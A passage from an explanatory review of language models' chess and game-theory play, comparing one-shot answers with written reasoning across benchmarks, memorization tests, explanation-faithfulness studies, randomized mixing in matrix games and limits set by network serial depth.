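| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.2% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.3% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | – | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| o3 | – | 98.0% | 86.9% |

The first four models did at least as well from the record as from the board when they were allowed to reason, while the other four lost between 11 and 47 percentage points. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to rebuild the board from the moves, often making errors in long games. GPT-4.1 and Qwen mostly carried on from the last move. The researchers call this laziness, though continuing a record is what such models have been trained on most. It led GPT-4.1 to choose weaker moves, with 20.2% among Stockfish's top three,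 compared with 29.3% when it was given the board.

### The odd case of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is a 2023 OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, found that year that it could play chess well when prompted with an unfinished game record. In the comparison by Ruoss and colleagues, it is rated 1755 against bots on Lichess and solves 66.5% of the puzzles, a higher share than AlphaZero's policy network solves. Its rating implies an expected score of about 15% against DeepMind's smallest chess transformer.

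Liu and colleagues write that deeper analysis showed a reliance on memorized patterns. Those patterns must be smaller than whole games, because most games soon leave known positions.

Later chat models have often seemed much worse. GPT-4.1 solved 7.2% of the puzzles in *ChessArena*, where a player choosing legal moves at random solved 0.7%. This score isn't directly comparable with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's, because the puzzles were different and GPT-4.1 was given a description of the board instead of a game record to continue. People have proposed several explanations for the apparent decline. OpenAI may have trained the older model on more or better game records. The later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant may have damaged the skill. Or the chat models may still have the skill, and a conversation may be a poor way to elicit it.

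Nobody outside OpenAI can test these effects on the original models, but Tang's results with small open models show that each is possible. RedPajama found 1.2% of the correct moves, while ChessGPT, the same model after training on chess text, found 27.9%. The chat version of ChessGPT found 21.3% and played legal moves less often (76.3% against 83.7%). The wording of the prompt also had large and erratic effects. Adding a line about how soon the player could force checkmate raised the share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% in one general model but cut it from 19.3% to 3.1% in RedPajama. A low score from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

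### Forbidding reasoning in the same model

The cleanest way to measure the value of written reasoning is to test the same model with and without it. *ChessArena* has one mode that rejects any answer containing reasoning and another that allows it. The ratings below come from games in which the prompt listed the legal moves. "Good moves" are those among Stockfish's top three in a separate test of 1,000 positions, where the prompt also listed the legal moves.

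| Player | Rating, reasoning allowed | Rating, reasoning forbidden | Good moves, allowed | Good moves, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1686 | 1583 | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1553 | 1382 | – | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1483 | 1369 | 24.9% | 17.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1654 | – | 26.1% | 22.5% |
| Random legal moves | – | 1524 | – | 14.8% |

The three models rated both with and without written reasoning each lost between 103 and 171 points when they had to answer at once. Each model's margins of error overlap, but a drop in all three is unlikely to be luck. Liu and colleagues' claim that banning written reasoning severely impairs play seems too strong for GPT-4.1, because its choice of single moves hardly changed.

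These ratings are meaningful only within the arena, where every player started at 1500, so the random player's 1524 does not mean it plays at club level. It finished above two of the three models that had to answer immediately. Liu and colleagues attribute such results mainly to forfeits, because some models kept giving illegal moves or wrongly formatted answers even when they were given the legal moves. Maia-1100, a network built to play like a human amateur, was rated 2220, well above every language model.

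Models that reason before they answer did much better. OpenAI's o3 chose one of Stockfish's top three moves in 62.0% of positions without a list of legal moves, and it solved 55.6% of the puzzles. But o3 and GPT-4.1 differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a closer comparison because they started from the same base model. V3 chose good moves in 18.8% of positions without reasoning, and R1 did so in 32.7% with reasoning. However, the training that taught R1 to reason may also have changed the moves it would choose without reasoning.

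### When written reasoning doesn't help

Shen and colleagues had more control over training because they built their own language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 81 tokens, enough for chess moves and little else. The models first learned to predict moves in human games on Lichess, with no engine evaluations. At this stage they answered puzzles without written reasoning, and they solved more puzzles as they trained more on games. For a given amount of computation, the model size that best predicted human moves was also close to the best size for solving puzzles.

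This supports premise 4 fairly directly, because no engine had labeled good moves for the models. The support is limited, though, because the models learned from games by people who had calculated some of their moves, and they seldom solved puzzles rated above 2400.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on puzzles. When the prompt ends with a special marker, a model writes out possible continuations before it moves. The published comparison uses separately trained models, although the marker appears to allow one model to be tested both ways. The two versions started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same number of puzzles, but one learned to give the solution immediately and the other learned to write continuations first.

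The version that answered immediately solved more puzzles on the first attempt. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the version with reasoning did better among the larger models, especially on hard puzzles. The two results are compatible. If *p* is the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Written continuations appear to have made the models less likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt but able to solve more puzzles when given several attempts. For example, suppose one model always solves the same 40 puzzles out of 100 and never solves the others. It scores 40% with either one attempt or sixteen. A second model that has a 30% chance on each of 80 puzzles, and none on the other 20, scores 24% with one attempt and nearly 80% with sixteen.

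One problem with written reasoning was that the model had to predict the opponent's replies. If it expected a different reply from the one in the puzzle, it went on to analyse the wrong line. When Shen and colleagues replaced the predicted replies with the real ones and let the model continue, accuracy on the first attempt improved. Another problem is that training on long reasoning gives the final answer a smaller share of the training signal. The researchers also accidentally failed to apply a planned adjustment to how the models encode token positions in longer texts, and fixing this improved results. The mistake may have hurt the reasoning version more, since written continuations make the text longer.

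Another small model guessed the continuations in the training data, so the result shows that the form of a search, with branches and replies, adds little if the predicted replies are poor, not that good reasoning is useless. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely solved puzzles, later improved both the candidate moves and the replies. The written trees became broader but hardly deeper, and the models still did poorly on puzzles with solutions longer than five moves.

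### Frontier scores with reasoning switched on

The best-known current scores come from tests that allow reasoning. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions, each with a single best move. The model receives a description of the board and can generate up to a million tokens before it submits an answer. If it runs out, it must immediately submit a move at its lowest reasoning effort, but that move still follows a very long analysis.

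When the test appeared in December 2025, the best score was below 40%. Epoch AI released a revised version in October 2026 and ran the models again. The results were broadly similar, though not exactly comparable. Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the ones they received were somewhat harder than the full set. The best two, with ratings of 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. The four who reported their times averaged two to seven minutes per puzzle, so people were calculating too.

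*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates full-game ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's own model, QUEEN, reaches 2697, close to the median grandmaster's blitz rating on Lichess, which the paper gives as 2730. QUEEN writes several sentences of analysis before it names a move. The other two are general models that normally reason before they answer, so their ratings belong with Epoch AI's scores. The one-shot results in *ChessArena* are for models from 2025, so comparing them with these newer models would mix the effect of reasoning with at least a year of progress.

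### Recall, pattern or calculation

A correct move chosen without written reasoning may come from memory of the position, a matching tactical pattern, or calculation inside the forward passes. New positions help rule out memory. Epoch AI generates them by playing each side's first six moves at random and letting weakened versions of Stockfish continue. It also discards puzzles whose answer captures an undefended piece or takes a valuable piece with a less valuable one, which removes some of the easiest patterns. The same positions would make a good test with reasoning switched off.

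Separating pattern recognition from calculation is harder. Tang trained KinGPT, a language model with only 25 million parameters that reads and writes single characters, to show how much a model can learn from a narrow training set. It was trained only on positions paired with their best moves, mostly from 13.3 million puzzle positions. None of the test positions were among them.

On the 300 checkmate puzzles, KinGPT chose a correct move in 84.6% of positions and solved 74.5% of the puzzles completely. ChessGPT, which is 120 times larger, scored 27.9% and 16.1%. Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT found the first move 70.3% of the time, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that writes reasoning before it answers. This second comparison is rougher because the two models answered different samples of puzzles.

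A version of KinGPT trained only on positions from complete engine games found 2.2% of the checkmate moves, and 28.3% of its moves were legal. It trained on only about 55,000 positions, so the result is weak evidence on whether games are worse training data than puzzles. It shows that a small set of positions and best moves isn't enough for such a model to learn even the rules.

Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a high puzzle score requires neither language nor broad knowledge of chess, and so isn't evidence of either. It doesn't establish whether KinGPT matches patterns or looks ahead. Leela's policy network also learned from positions and target moves, yet in some sacrifices it represents its own later move, and nobody has looked for such a representation in KinGPT.

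Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, measured general models' first impressions without having them write anything. The prompt gives a board description and asks for the best move, and the researcher calculates the probability of the text of each candidate. If a move *m* consists of tokens *x* with subscripts 1 to *n*, its score is

$$\operatorname{score}(m)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(x_j\mid \text{prompt},x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

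On 200 endgame puzzles, Llama-3.1-70B ranked the solution first in a short list of candidate moves 28.5% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 24.5% of the time. With six candidates, guessing would be right 17% of the time. When Qwen scored every legal move on 50 puzzles, it ranked the solution first on eight or nine of them (16% to 18%), which is probably well above chance, though the number of puzzles is small.

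This method can't produce an illegal move, so it shows how the model ranks legal moves but doesn't test whether the model follows the rules. A move could also rank first among the legal moves even if the model would almost never write it. In a separate analysis of 20 puzzles, the solution's average score in Qwen's last layer was −17.64, equivalent to a probability of about one in 46 million.

Parfenova also shifted one king or pawn in 25 puzzles, and the model's move changed in 96% of the altered positions. A model that only recognized the general type of endgame would probably have given the same move more often. But a model that is close to guessing would also change its moves, and the test doesn't measure whether the new moves were good. The patching experiments on Leela were more informative because they began with puzzles the network solved and changed a detail that mattered only for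 a later move.

### Asking the model why

Researchers trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer chess puzzles with only the first move, then asked them why they chose their moves. Both models became better at the puzzles, but their explanations did not improve. Llama invented reasons and referred to pieces by their squares, as if "a1" were the name of a piece, while gpt-oss-20b became less able to discuss chess coherently.

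That could mean the models had no access to the computation behind their moves, or that long training on moves alone had damaged their ability to talk about chess. The researchers could not separate the two explanations. A related experiment with a small invented board game suggests that such damage may not be the whole explanation. The models in that experiment could reason in words, and training rewarded correct moves. They learned to play but still didn't state the correct rules or give sound reasons for their moves.

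Parfenova tested explanations by how well they identify a move. GPT-4.1-mini chose moves in endgame puzzles and explained them. Parfenova removed move notation and other direct hints from the explanations, then gave each one to a model with the position and asked which move it supported. When GPT-4.1-mini read its own explanations, it recovered its chosen move 38% to 40% of the time but named the puzzle's solution only 6% to 9% of the time. The explanations therefore supported the model's choice more often than the correct move.

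Even the 38% is hard to attribute to the explanations, because GPT-4.1-mini may have chosen the same move again from the position alone. Other models recovered far fewer moves. On a subset of 50 puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B named GPT-4.1-mini's move 4.7% of the time from the position alone and 7.3% with the masked explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. With the unmasked explanation, it named the move 68.0% of the time, mainly because the text revealed it.

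Correct chess vocabulary did not indicate a correct move. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned a theme typical of such endings were easier to match to the chosen move than those that did not (52.0% against 40.0%), but the moves were correct less often (9.2% against 14.3%).

Reasoning written before a move can still affect the choice without being a sound analysis of the position, and may make the choice worse. When Qwen2.5-32B received a brief explanation taken from a different puzzle, the share of puzzles in which it ranked the solution among its top three moves fell from 42% to 26%.

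None of these tests shows directly how a model arrived at its move. Even if a masked explanation identifies the move perfectly, the model may have composed it to fit the move. Training on correct answers doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning reflects how the model chose either. Tang notes that C1-4B's reinforcement learning rewarded only the final move, and cites work by Valmeekam and colleagues in which models did as well or better when their reasoning text was replaced with incorrect text.

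Most language models also play too poorly for their explanations to be worth reading. QUEEN addresses this weakness by connecting a language model to a Leela network that is already close to superhuman without search. In each round of training, the model explains the positions after its most promising moves, combines those explanations into one for the original position, and learns to produce the combined explanation directly. This resembles expert iteration, except that the model learns from explanations instead of visit counts. Over seven rounds, the model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

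Bhaskar and colleagues had language models judge the explanations, and the models rated them as fluent as those of GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly as coherent. An explanation that fits a strong move can help a student of the game, but the Leela network may favour that move for reasons missing from the explanation. A more direct test would be to change a claim in the explanation and check whether QUEEN then chooses a different move.

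## One-shot choices in matrix and guessing games

In chess, a strong move is usually strong against any opponent, but in some simpler games the right choice depends on what the other player is about to do. In a *matrix game*, each player picks one of a few options without seeing the other's pick, and a table gives the payoffs for every combination. There are no future positions to search, so a player can plan only by predicting an opponent who is trying to do the same. Matrix games therefore test whether a language model's one-shot answer takes an opponent into account, without also testing how far ahead the model can look.

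### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In a guessing game that economists call a *beauty contest*, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

Suppose the group is large and the other players choose at random. The average will be close to 50, so the *best reply*, the choice that does best against what the others do, is about 33.3. If the others all work that out and guess 33.3, the best reply is 22.2, and one step further it is 14.8. *Level-k reasoning* classifies players by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player ignores the others, and a level-*k* player gives the best reply to players one level below. The guess at level *k* is then

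$$g_k = 50\times\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

The equilibrium comes from ruling out bad guesses. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so any higher guess is *dominated*, meaning some other guess never does worse and sometimes does better. If nobody makes a dominated guess, the target can't exceed 44.4, so guesses above 44.4 are ruled out too. Repeating this step rules out guesses above 29.6, and so on down to 0. If everyone guesses 0, nobody gains by changing alone.

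When people play, 0 seldom wins. In experiments Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22, so the target was close to 25. Someone who had only read that 22 is a clever answer would have done well in that group without reasoning about the other players.

When only two players try to guess two-thirds of the average, the remembered answer of 22 is a mistake. The average is the midpoint between the two guesses, and two-thirds of it is always nearer to the lower one. The lower guess therefore always wins, so 22 loses to 21, and 0 can never lose.

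### A game that requires chance

Matching pennies, the coin game used to illustrate DeepNash's training, has an asymmetric version in which one prize is larger. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

As in rock-paper-scissors, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If Row always plays heads to try to win 9, Column always plays tails and Row earns nothing.

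The equilibrium is a pair of random mixtures, each of which leaves the other player with nothing to gain from favouring either option. If Column plays heads with probability *q*, Row earns 9*q* on average from heads and 1 − *q* from tails. If Row plays heads with probability *p*, Column earns 1 − *p* from heads and *p* from tails. Both players are indifferent when

$$9q = 1-q \;\Rightarrow\; q = 0.1, \qquad 1-p = p \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.5$$

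So Row should still mix 50:50 despite the large prize, while Column should adjust by playing heads only 10% of the time. A level-1 Row player instead expects Column to choose at random, compares an average of 4.5 from heads with 0.5 from tails, and picks heads. A level-2 Column player expects this and picks tails. Row's level-1 choice depends only on Row's own payoffs, whereas Column's only reason to prefer tails is a prediction about Row.

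### What one answer leaves open

If a model playing Row answers "heads", its strategy could be 50% heads, 96% heads or always heads. We can't tell which from one answer, although these strategies differ enormously in how exploitable they are.

When the model answers with a single token, without reasoning first, a researcher who can see its output probabilities can read the whole mixture from one forward pass, much as Parfenova did with chess moves. Without those probabilities, the researcher has to ask many times and count the answers. Counting is imprecise. For an option chosen about half the time, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points with 40 answers and still 4.5 with 480. But counting also works when the model reasons first. A single forward pass isn't enough then, because the probability of the final letter depends on reasoning that varies from one reply to the next.

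Each repetition of a one-shot choice needs a new conversation, because a model's earlier choices can affect its later ones. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to make two choices in a single reply, each with a given probability of being "1". When that probability was 49%, the first choice was almost never "1" and the second almost always was, apparently to compensate for the first.

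Both methods depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. With two options, a temperature of *T* divides the log odds by *T*. A model that gives heads 90% at a temperature of 1 will choose it 75% of the time at 2, 99.98% of the time at 0.25, and always at 0. The person running the model therefore sets part of the "strategy". Raising the temperature moves every mixture towards 50:50, whether or not that is a better way to play the game.

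### Matrix games answered at once

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023 preprint; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 144 games with two players and two options each. The models played each other for ten rounds at a temperature of 0. The researchers labelled the options F and J and asked for a single token, so every choice was a one-shot answer. But the prompts for later rounds included the earlier results, so the models could react to them.

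The models did best in games where both players want the same outcome, and also did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, betrayal is the dominant strategy because it earns a player more whatever the other does, so the player doesn't need to predict the other's move. The models did worse in games that require coordination, such as the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people prefer different outings but would both rather go together than apart. People often solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a simple program that did so.

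GPT-4 could predict the other player's choices, so lack of information doesn't explain the failure. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to state a prediction before choosing. Like Leela, which finds some chess solutions and then discards them, GPT-4 could produce the relevant information but did not reliably use it when choosing.

The 2025 survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* also concludes that models such as GPT-4 often miss the best option in games of this size. Those models are now several generations old, and sampling at temperature 0 can't show whether a model randomizes its choices.

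In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested newer models on the asymmetric game. Three of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. The prompt describes a single simultaneous choice against "another participant", lists the dollar earnings for each outcome and, with reasoning off, asks for only one letter. Foster used twelve versions of each prompt, varying the letters and the order of the options, and collected 40 answers to each version at three prize sizes.

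Foster's payoffs include a fixed amount for every outcome. If we subtract that amount and divide by the smaller prize, his game matches the one in the table above, except that Row earns 3 or 7 instead of 9 for matching on heads. The entries below show how often each model chose the option corresponding to heads at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Reasoning | Row, prize 3 | Row, prize 7 | Column, prize 3 | Column, prize 7 |
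|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | – | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 4 | Off | 55.8% | 97.2% | 32.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 4 | On | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | Off | 65.2% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8 | On | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Off | 54.2% | 55.4% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | On | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

Column's choices are the better test of whether a model considers its opponent, because Column's own payoffs are the same at either prize. When answering immediately, Qwen and Nemotron chose heads slightly more than half the time, although Row's large prize is a good reason to avoid heads. Gemma shifted away from heads, but its answers varied so much between prompts that the shift could be due to chance. With reasoning on, Qwen almost never chose heads. In replies that Foster read, it usually worked out that the large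 prize would attract Row, and then avoided heads. Writing out the reasoning thus added a step that Qwen's immediate answers lacked. It didn't do so for Nemotron, which chose the first option on the list in 95.5% of its reasoned answers as Column.

The same models were easier to beat as Row when they reasoned. Someone who always played tails would win about 65% of games against Qwen's immediate answers and 99% against its reasoned ones. All 28 of the reasoned replies by Gemma and Qwen that Foster read contained a correct calculation of the equilibrium mixture, followed by an argument for picking one option.

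Immediate answers can average near 50% and still be predictable. In the game with a prize of 3, Gemma chose heads 55.8% of the time overall. But when the dollar amounts were based on $100, it chose the first option listed in all 480 answers. Half the prompts listed heads first, so Gemma chose heads exactly 50% of the time, but an opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted every choice. Labels also affected the choices. Nemotron chose an option 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

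Foster also removed the opponent and told the models to choose a letter with a stated probability. Answering immediately, Gemma chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 trials with unequal probabilities. Nemotron chose a letter 56% of the time when told to choose it with 1% probability. Qwen came closest, with an average error of 9.1 percentage points, but reasoning raised its error to 18.4. These models therefore fail to randomize as instructed even when they don't have to work out the probabilities themselves.

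A network can mix well in a single forward pass, as DeepNash and the Barrage network learned to do through self-play. Predictable play lowered their scores in training. Learning to predict text carries no such penalty, and Yang and Zhang suspect that later training on questions with one correct answer discourages varied answers further. With reasoning on and a tool that supplies random numbers, all six models that Foster tested came within about three points of the stated probabilities on average. In the game itself, though, Gemma requested a random number in only 7% of its decisions at the two larger prizes.

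### How people play the same games

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested people on asymmetric matching pennies in 2001. According to Foster, 96% of those playing Row chose heads in the version that corresponds to a prize of 7. Gemma chose heads in 97.2% of its immediate answers. This similarity doesn't show that Gemma chose heads for the same reason, and the human figure comes from many people, while Gemma's comes from one model answering variations of one question. At the smaller prize, Gemma's choices depended on the order in which the options were listed. People also respond to the labels and positions of options, but Foster's comparison doesn't show whether they do so as strongly as Gemma.

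People are also imperfect at mixing. In laboratory games that require mixing, the average over many people is often close to equilibrium even though individuals depart from it, so pooled human results can mislead in the same way as Gemma's 55.8%. Professional tennis players and penalty takers, who play such games repeatedly for high stakes, come closer to the right mixture.

*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) provides a broader human baseline of over 90,000 first choices in more than 2,400 computer-generated matrix games. It describes equilibrium as a limited explanation of what people do in such games. A model that departs from equilibrium may therefore still resemble people, and may even do well against them, as a guess of 22 does in a large beauty contest.

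### Guessing and money requests

Many beauty-contest experiments with language models don't test one-shot answers, because the prompts encourage reasoning. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the two-player version, in which a guess of 0 can't lose, but tells the model to think carefully and explain its thinking. A beauty-contest experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares step-by-step instructions with a "standard" prompt, but the standard prompt also includes an instruction to "reflect" on the rules before answering.

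*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a three-player guessing contest between ChatGPT 3.5, Claude 2 and a human participant. Both models guessed 50, the level-0 answer, so any human guess below 50 would have won. The models may have written some reasoning before giving the number, which would, if anything, make the result worse for them.

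More detailed evidence comes from the *11–20 money request game*, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20. Asking for 20 is safe and requires no thought about the opponent, so it counts as level 0. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on.

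No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium. To find the mixture, let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the opponent asks for *x*. Asking for 20 always earns 20, and asking for a lower *x* earns *x* + 20*P*(*x* + 1) on average. Every request in the mixture must earn the same, so

$$x+20\,P(x+1)=20 \;\Rightarrow\; P(x+1)=\frac{20-x}{20}$$

This gives probabilities of 5% for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, and 25% each for 16 and 15. Lower requests earn too little to be worth making.

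In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave this game to eight models in early 2024, in 1,000 separate sessions each, at a temperature of 0.5. They asked for a number and a reason. The number comes first in the sample answers used in another part of the study. If the models kept to that order, they chose before writing any explanation, though asking for the number alone would be a stricter test.

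| Player | Typical request | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (108) | 17 | – | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 19 every time | 19.00 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19 almost every time | 19.01 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20 almost every time | 19.99 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Widely spread | 15.51 | All levels |

An opponent who knew that GPT-4 always asks for 19 could ask for 18 and earn 38 shekels every time, compared with an average of 20 in equilibrium. GPT-3.5 was less predictable, but its variety doesn't indicate deeper thought, since its explanations often wrongly described 12, 15 or 16 as the request that would earn the most.

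The levels are only labels for answers. GPT-4 may have chosen 19 as the best reply to a naive opponent, or because 19 is an obvious number just below the maximum. Some of Claude's explanations claimed that the bonus goes to the player who asks for one shekel *more*, which would make 20 a sensible reply to 19. An answer of 20 can therefore come from a model that has misread the rules or from one that is playing safe. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same scale of levels, but doesn't compare its models with the mixed equilibrium because it asks each one for a single action.

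GPT-4 still chose 19 every time when told to think step by step. Other models' answers were less stable. When Gao and colleagues repeated the basic test in October, Claude 3 Sonnet had switched from almost always choosing 20 to almost always choosing 19.

### Testing for remembered answers

A model may give a good answer in a famous game because its training data described the game. Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to recite the rules of the two-thirds game and the 11–20 game. The models recited the rules of the two-thirds game correctly in 75% to 100% of attempts. For the 11–20 game, the best model was correct in only 2.9% of attempts.

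Earlier studies had rated language models' reasoning in beauty contests as at least as deep as people's, but in the less familiar 11–20 game most models fell two levels short. Recall would produce that pattern, but the games also differ in other ways. For example, only the 11–20 game offers an option with a guaranteed payoff. Being able to recite the rules also doesn't prove that a model's guess came from memory, and a model might have absorbed the usual answer without being able to recite the rules. The recitation test is therefore good evidence that recall is possible but weak evidence that it caused the result.

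Changing the game is more informative if the change makes the remembered answer wrong. Several recent experiments use changes of this kind.

| Change | Answers a model might remember | Answers that fit the changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds game, range 0 to 200 | 33 or 22 | 66.7 at level 1, 44.4 at level 2 |
| Multiplier of one-half | 33 or 22 | 25 at level 1, 12.5 at level 2 |
| Other players choose at random | 22 or 0 | About 33 in a large group |
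| 11–20 game, bonus for exceeding the other player | 17 to 19 | 20 |

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the range, the multiplier and the prize, and presents the beauty contest through new stories. In one story, the players seem to be forecasting investors' mood, and in another they seem to be predicting how many viewers will give a new show five stars. The prompt asks for one integer, which suits a one-shot test. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version with a multiplier of one-half. An answer of 0 is uninformative in both designs, because 0 is an equilibrium whenever the multiplier is below 1, whatever the range. A multiplier of 1.5 would be a harder test, since guesses at successive levels of reasoning would rise from 50 to 75 to 100.

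Information about the opponents can change the right answer while the rules stay the same. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) includes a version of the two-thirds game in which the player is told that the others are stupid and will choose at random. A model that has learned only that clever players guess 0 will guess much too low in this version.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reverses the bonus in the 11–20 game. It classes a model as following the payoffs if at least 70% of its decisions fit the new rules, and as following the script if at most 30% do. In this game, evidence that a model follows the payoffs has to come from a change in its answer between the two versions. Claude 3 Sonnet almost always asked for 20 under the original rules, and it would appear to follow the new payoffs perfectly if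 it kept doing so.

Gao and colleagues made such a comparison using two variants from the original human experiments. In the "costless" variant, a request of 20 earns 20 and every lower number earns 17 before any bonus, so going below 19 costs no more than choosing 19. GPT-4 still chose 19 every time, although it had explained its original choice as a way to limit losses. GPT-3.5 went from widely spread answers to 19 every time, while people's choices hardly changed.

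The "cycle" variant also gives the bonus to a player who asks for 20 when the other asks for 11. *General Social Agents* (2025) points out that this leaves the equilibrium unchanged, because nobody asks for 11 in equilibrium, yet people shifted towards higher requests. GPT-4 didn't change its answer here either. A perfect player wouldn't have done so, but GPT-4's fixed request of 19 wasn't the equilibrium strategy, so its stability is no evidence of understanding.

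Translating a game's rules should not change the answer, but GPT-4 switched from 19 to 20 when Gao and colleagues translated the rules into Chinese. Multiplying every prize in Foster's matrix game by ten should not change the answer either. But at the largest prize for matching heads, Gemma's immediate answers as Column were 20.8% heads with a base amount of $10, 39.8% with $100, and 24.8% with $1,000. Neither recalling a textbook solution nor calculating from the payoffs would explain this pattern. The amounts seem to have affected the answer as arbitrarily as the labels did.

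Renaming the options doesn't reliably hide a famous game. Foster's prompts used neutral letters and dollar amounts and didn't mention pennies. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, which he tested only with reasoning on, still named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its answers as Row when the prize was 3 and in 27% when it was 7. It evidently recognized the game's structure, even though Goeree and Holt hadn't used the version with a prize of 3. The other five models almost never named them. An answer given without reasoning wouldn't reveal this kind of recognition.

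Generated games guard against memorized solutions better than renamed games do, because no textbook contains their solutions. The 2,400 games from the human study would suit a one-shot test well. Researchers could compare each model's answer probabilities with the choices people made in the same game, then change one player's payoffs at a time. A model that changes its choice only when its own payoffs change is not accounting for its opponent's payoffs, even if its average choices resemble people's.

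## Limits set by network depth and training signal

Reasoning about an opponent in a matrix game takes only a few steps. A level-2 player, for example, has to work out the level-1 choice before replying to it. Chess can require many more steps, each depending on the result of the one before. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers in which to carry out these steps, whereas a search can continue until time runs out.

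### Counting dependent steps

The *serial depth* of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each uses the result of the one before. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so they don't increase the serial depth. In the small game tree from the opening section, a program can compare Black's replies to A while it compares the replies to B, but it can't choose between A and B until it has finished both comparisons.

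*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this idea into a number for neural networks. It treats a network as a circuit whose gates each combine at most two numbers, and takes the depth of the shallowest reasonably small circuit that computes the same function. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, for instance, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, until one number remains. Without the size limit, every function would be shallow, because a giant table of answers could replace any calculation, as a tablebase does for chess endgames.

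Depth grows in proportion to the number of layers but only slowly with their width. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* numbers per token and *S* tokens, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

Leela's T82 network has 15 layers, 768 numbers per square and 64 squares, so its depth is about 15 × (40 + 6 + 17) = 945 sequential steps, though the formula assumes some design details that may not match T82's. Doubling the width would add 60 steps, while doubling the number of layers would add 945. But each layer uses about 60 steps for its internal sums, so one conclusion about the board can feed into the next only about 15 times. A tree search that runs the network 400 times in succession, using earlier results to decide where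 to look next, has a chain hundreds of times longer.

A language model can lengthen its chain of serial steps by writing out its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure *opaque* serial depth, the longest chain that doesn't pass through readable text. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models rise from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to only 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, because the extra parameters mostly add width.

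### The complexity argument

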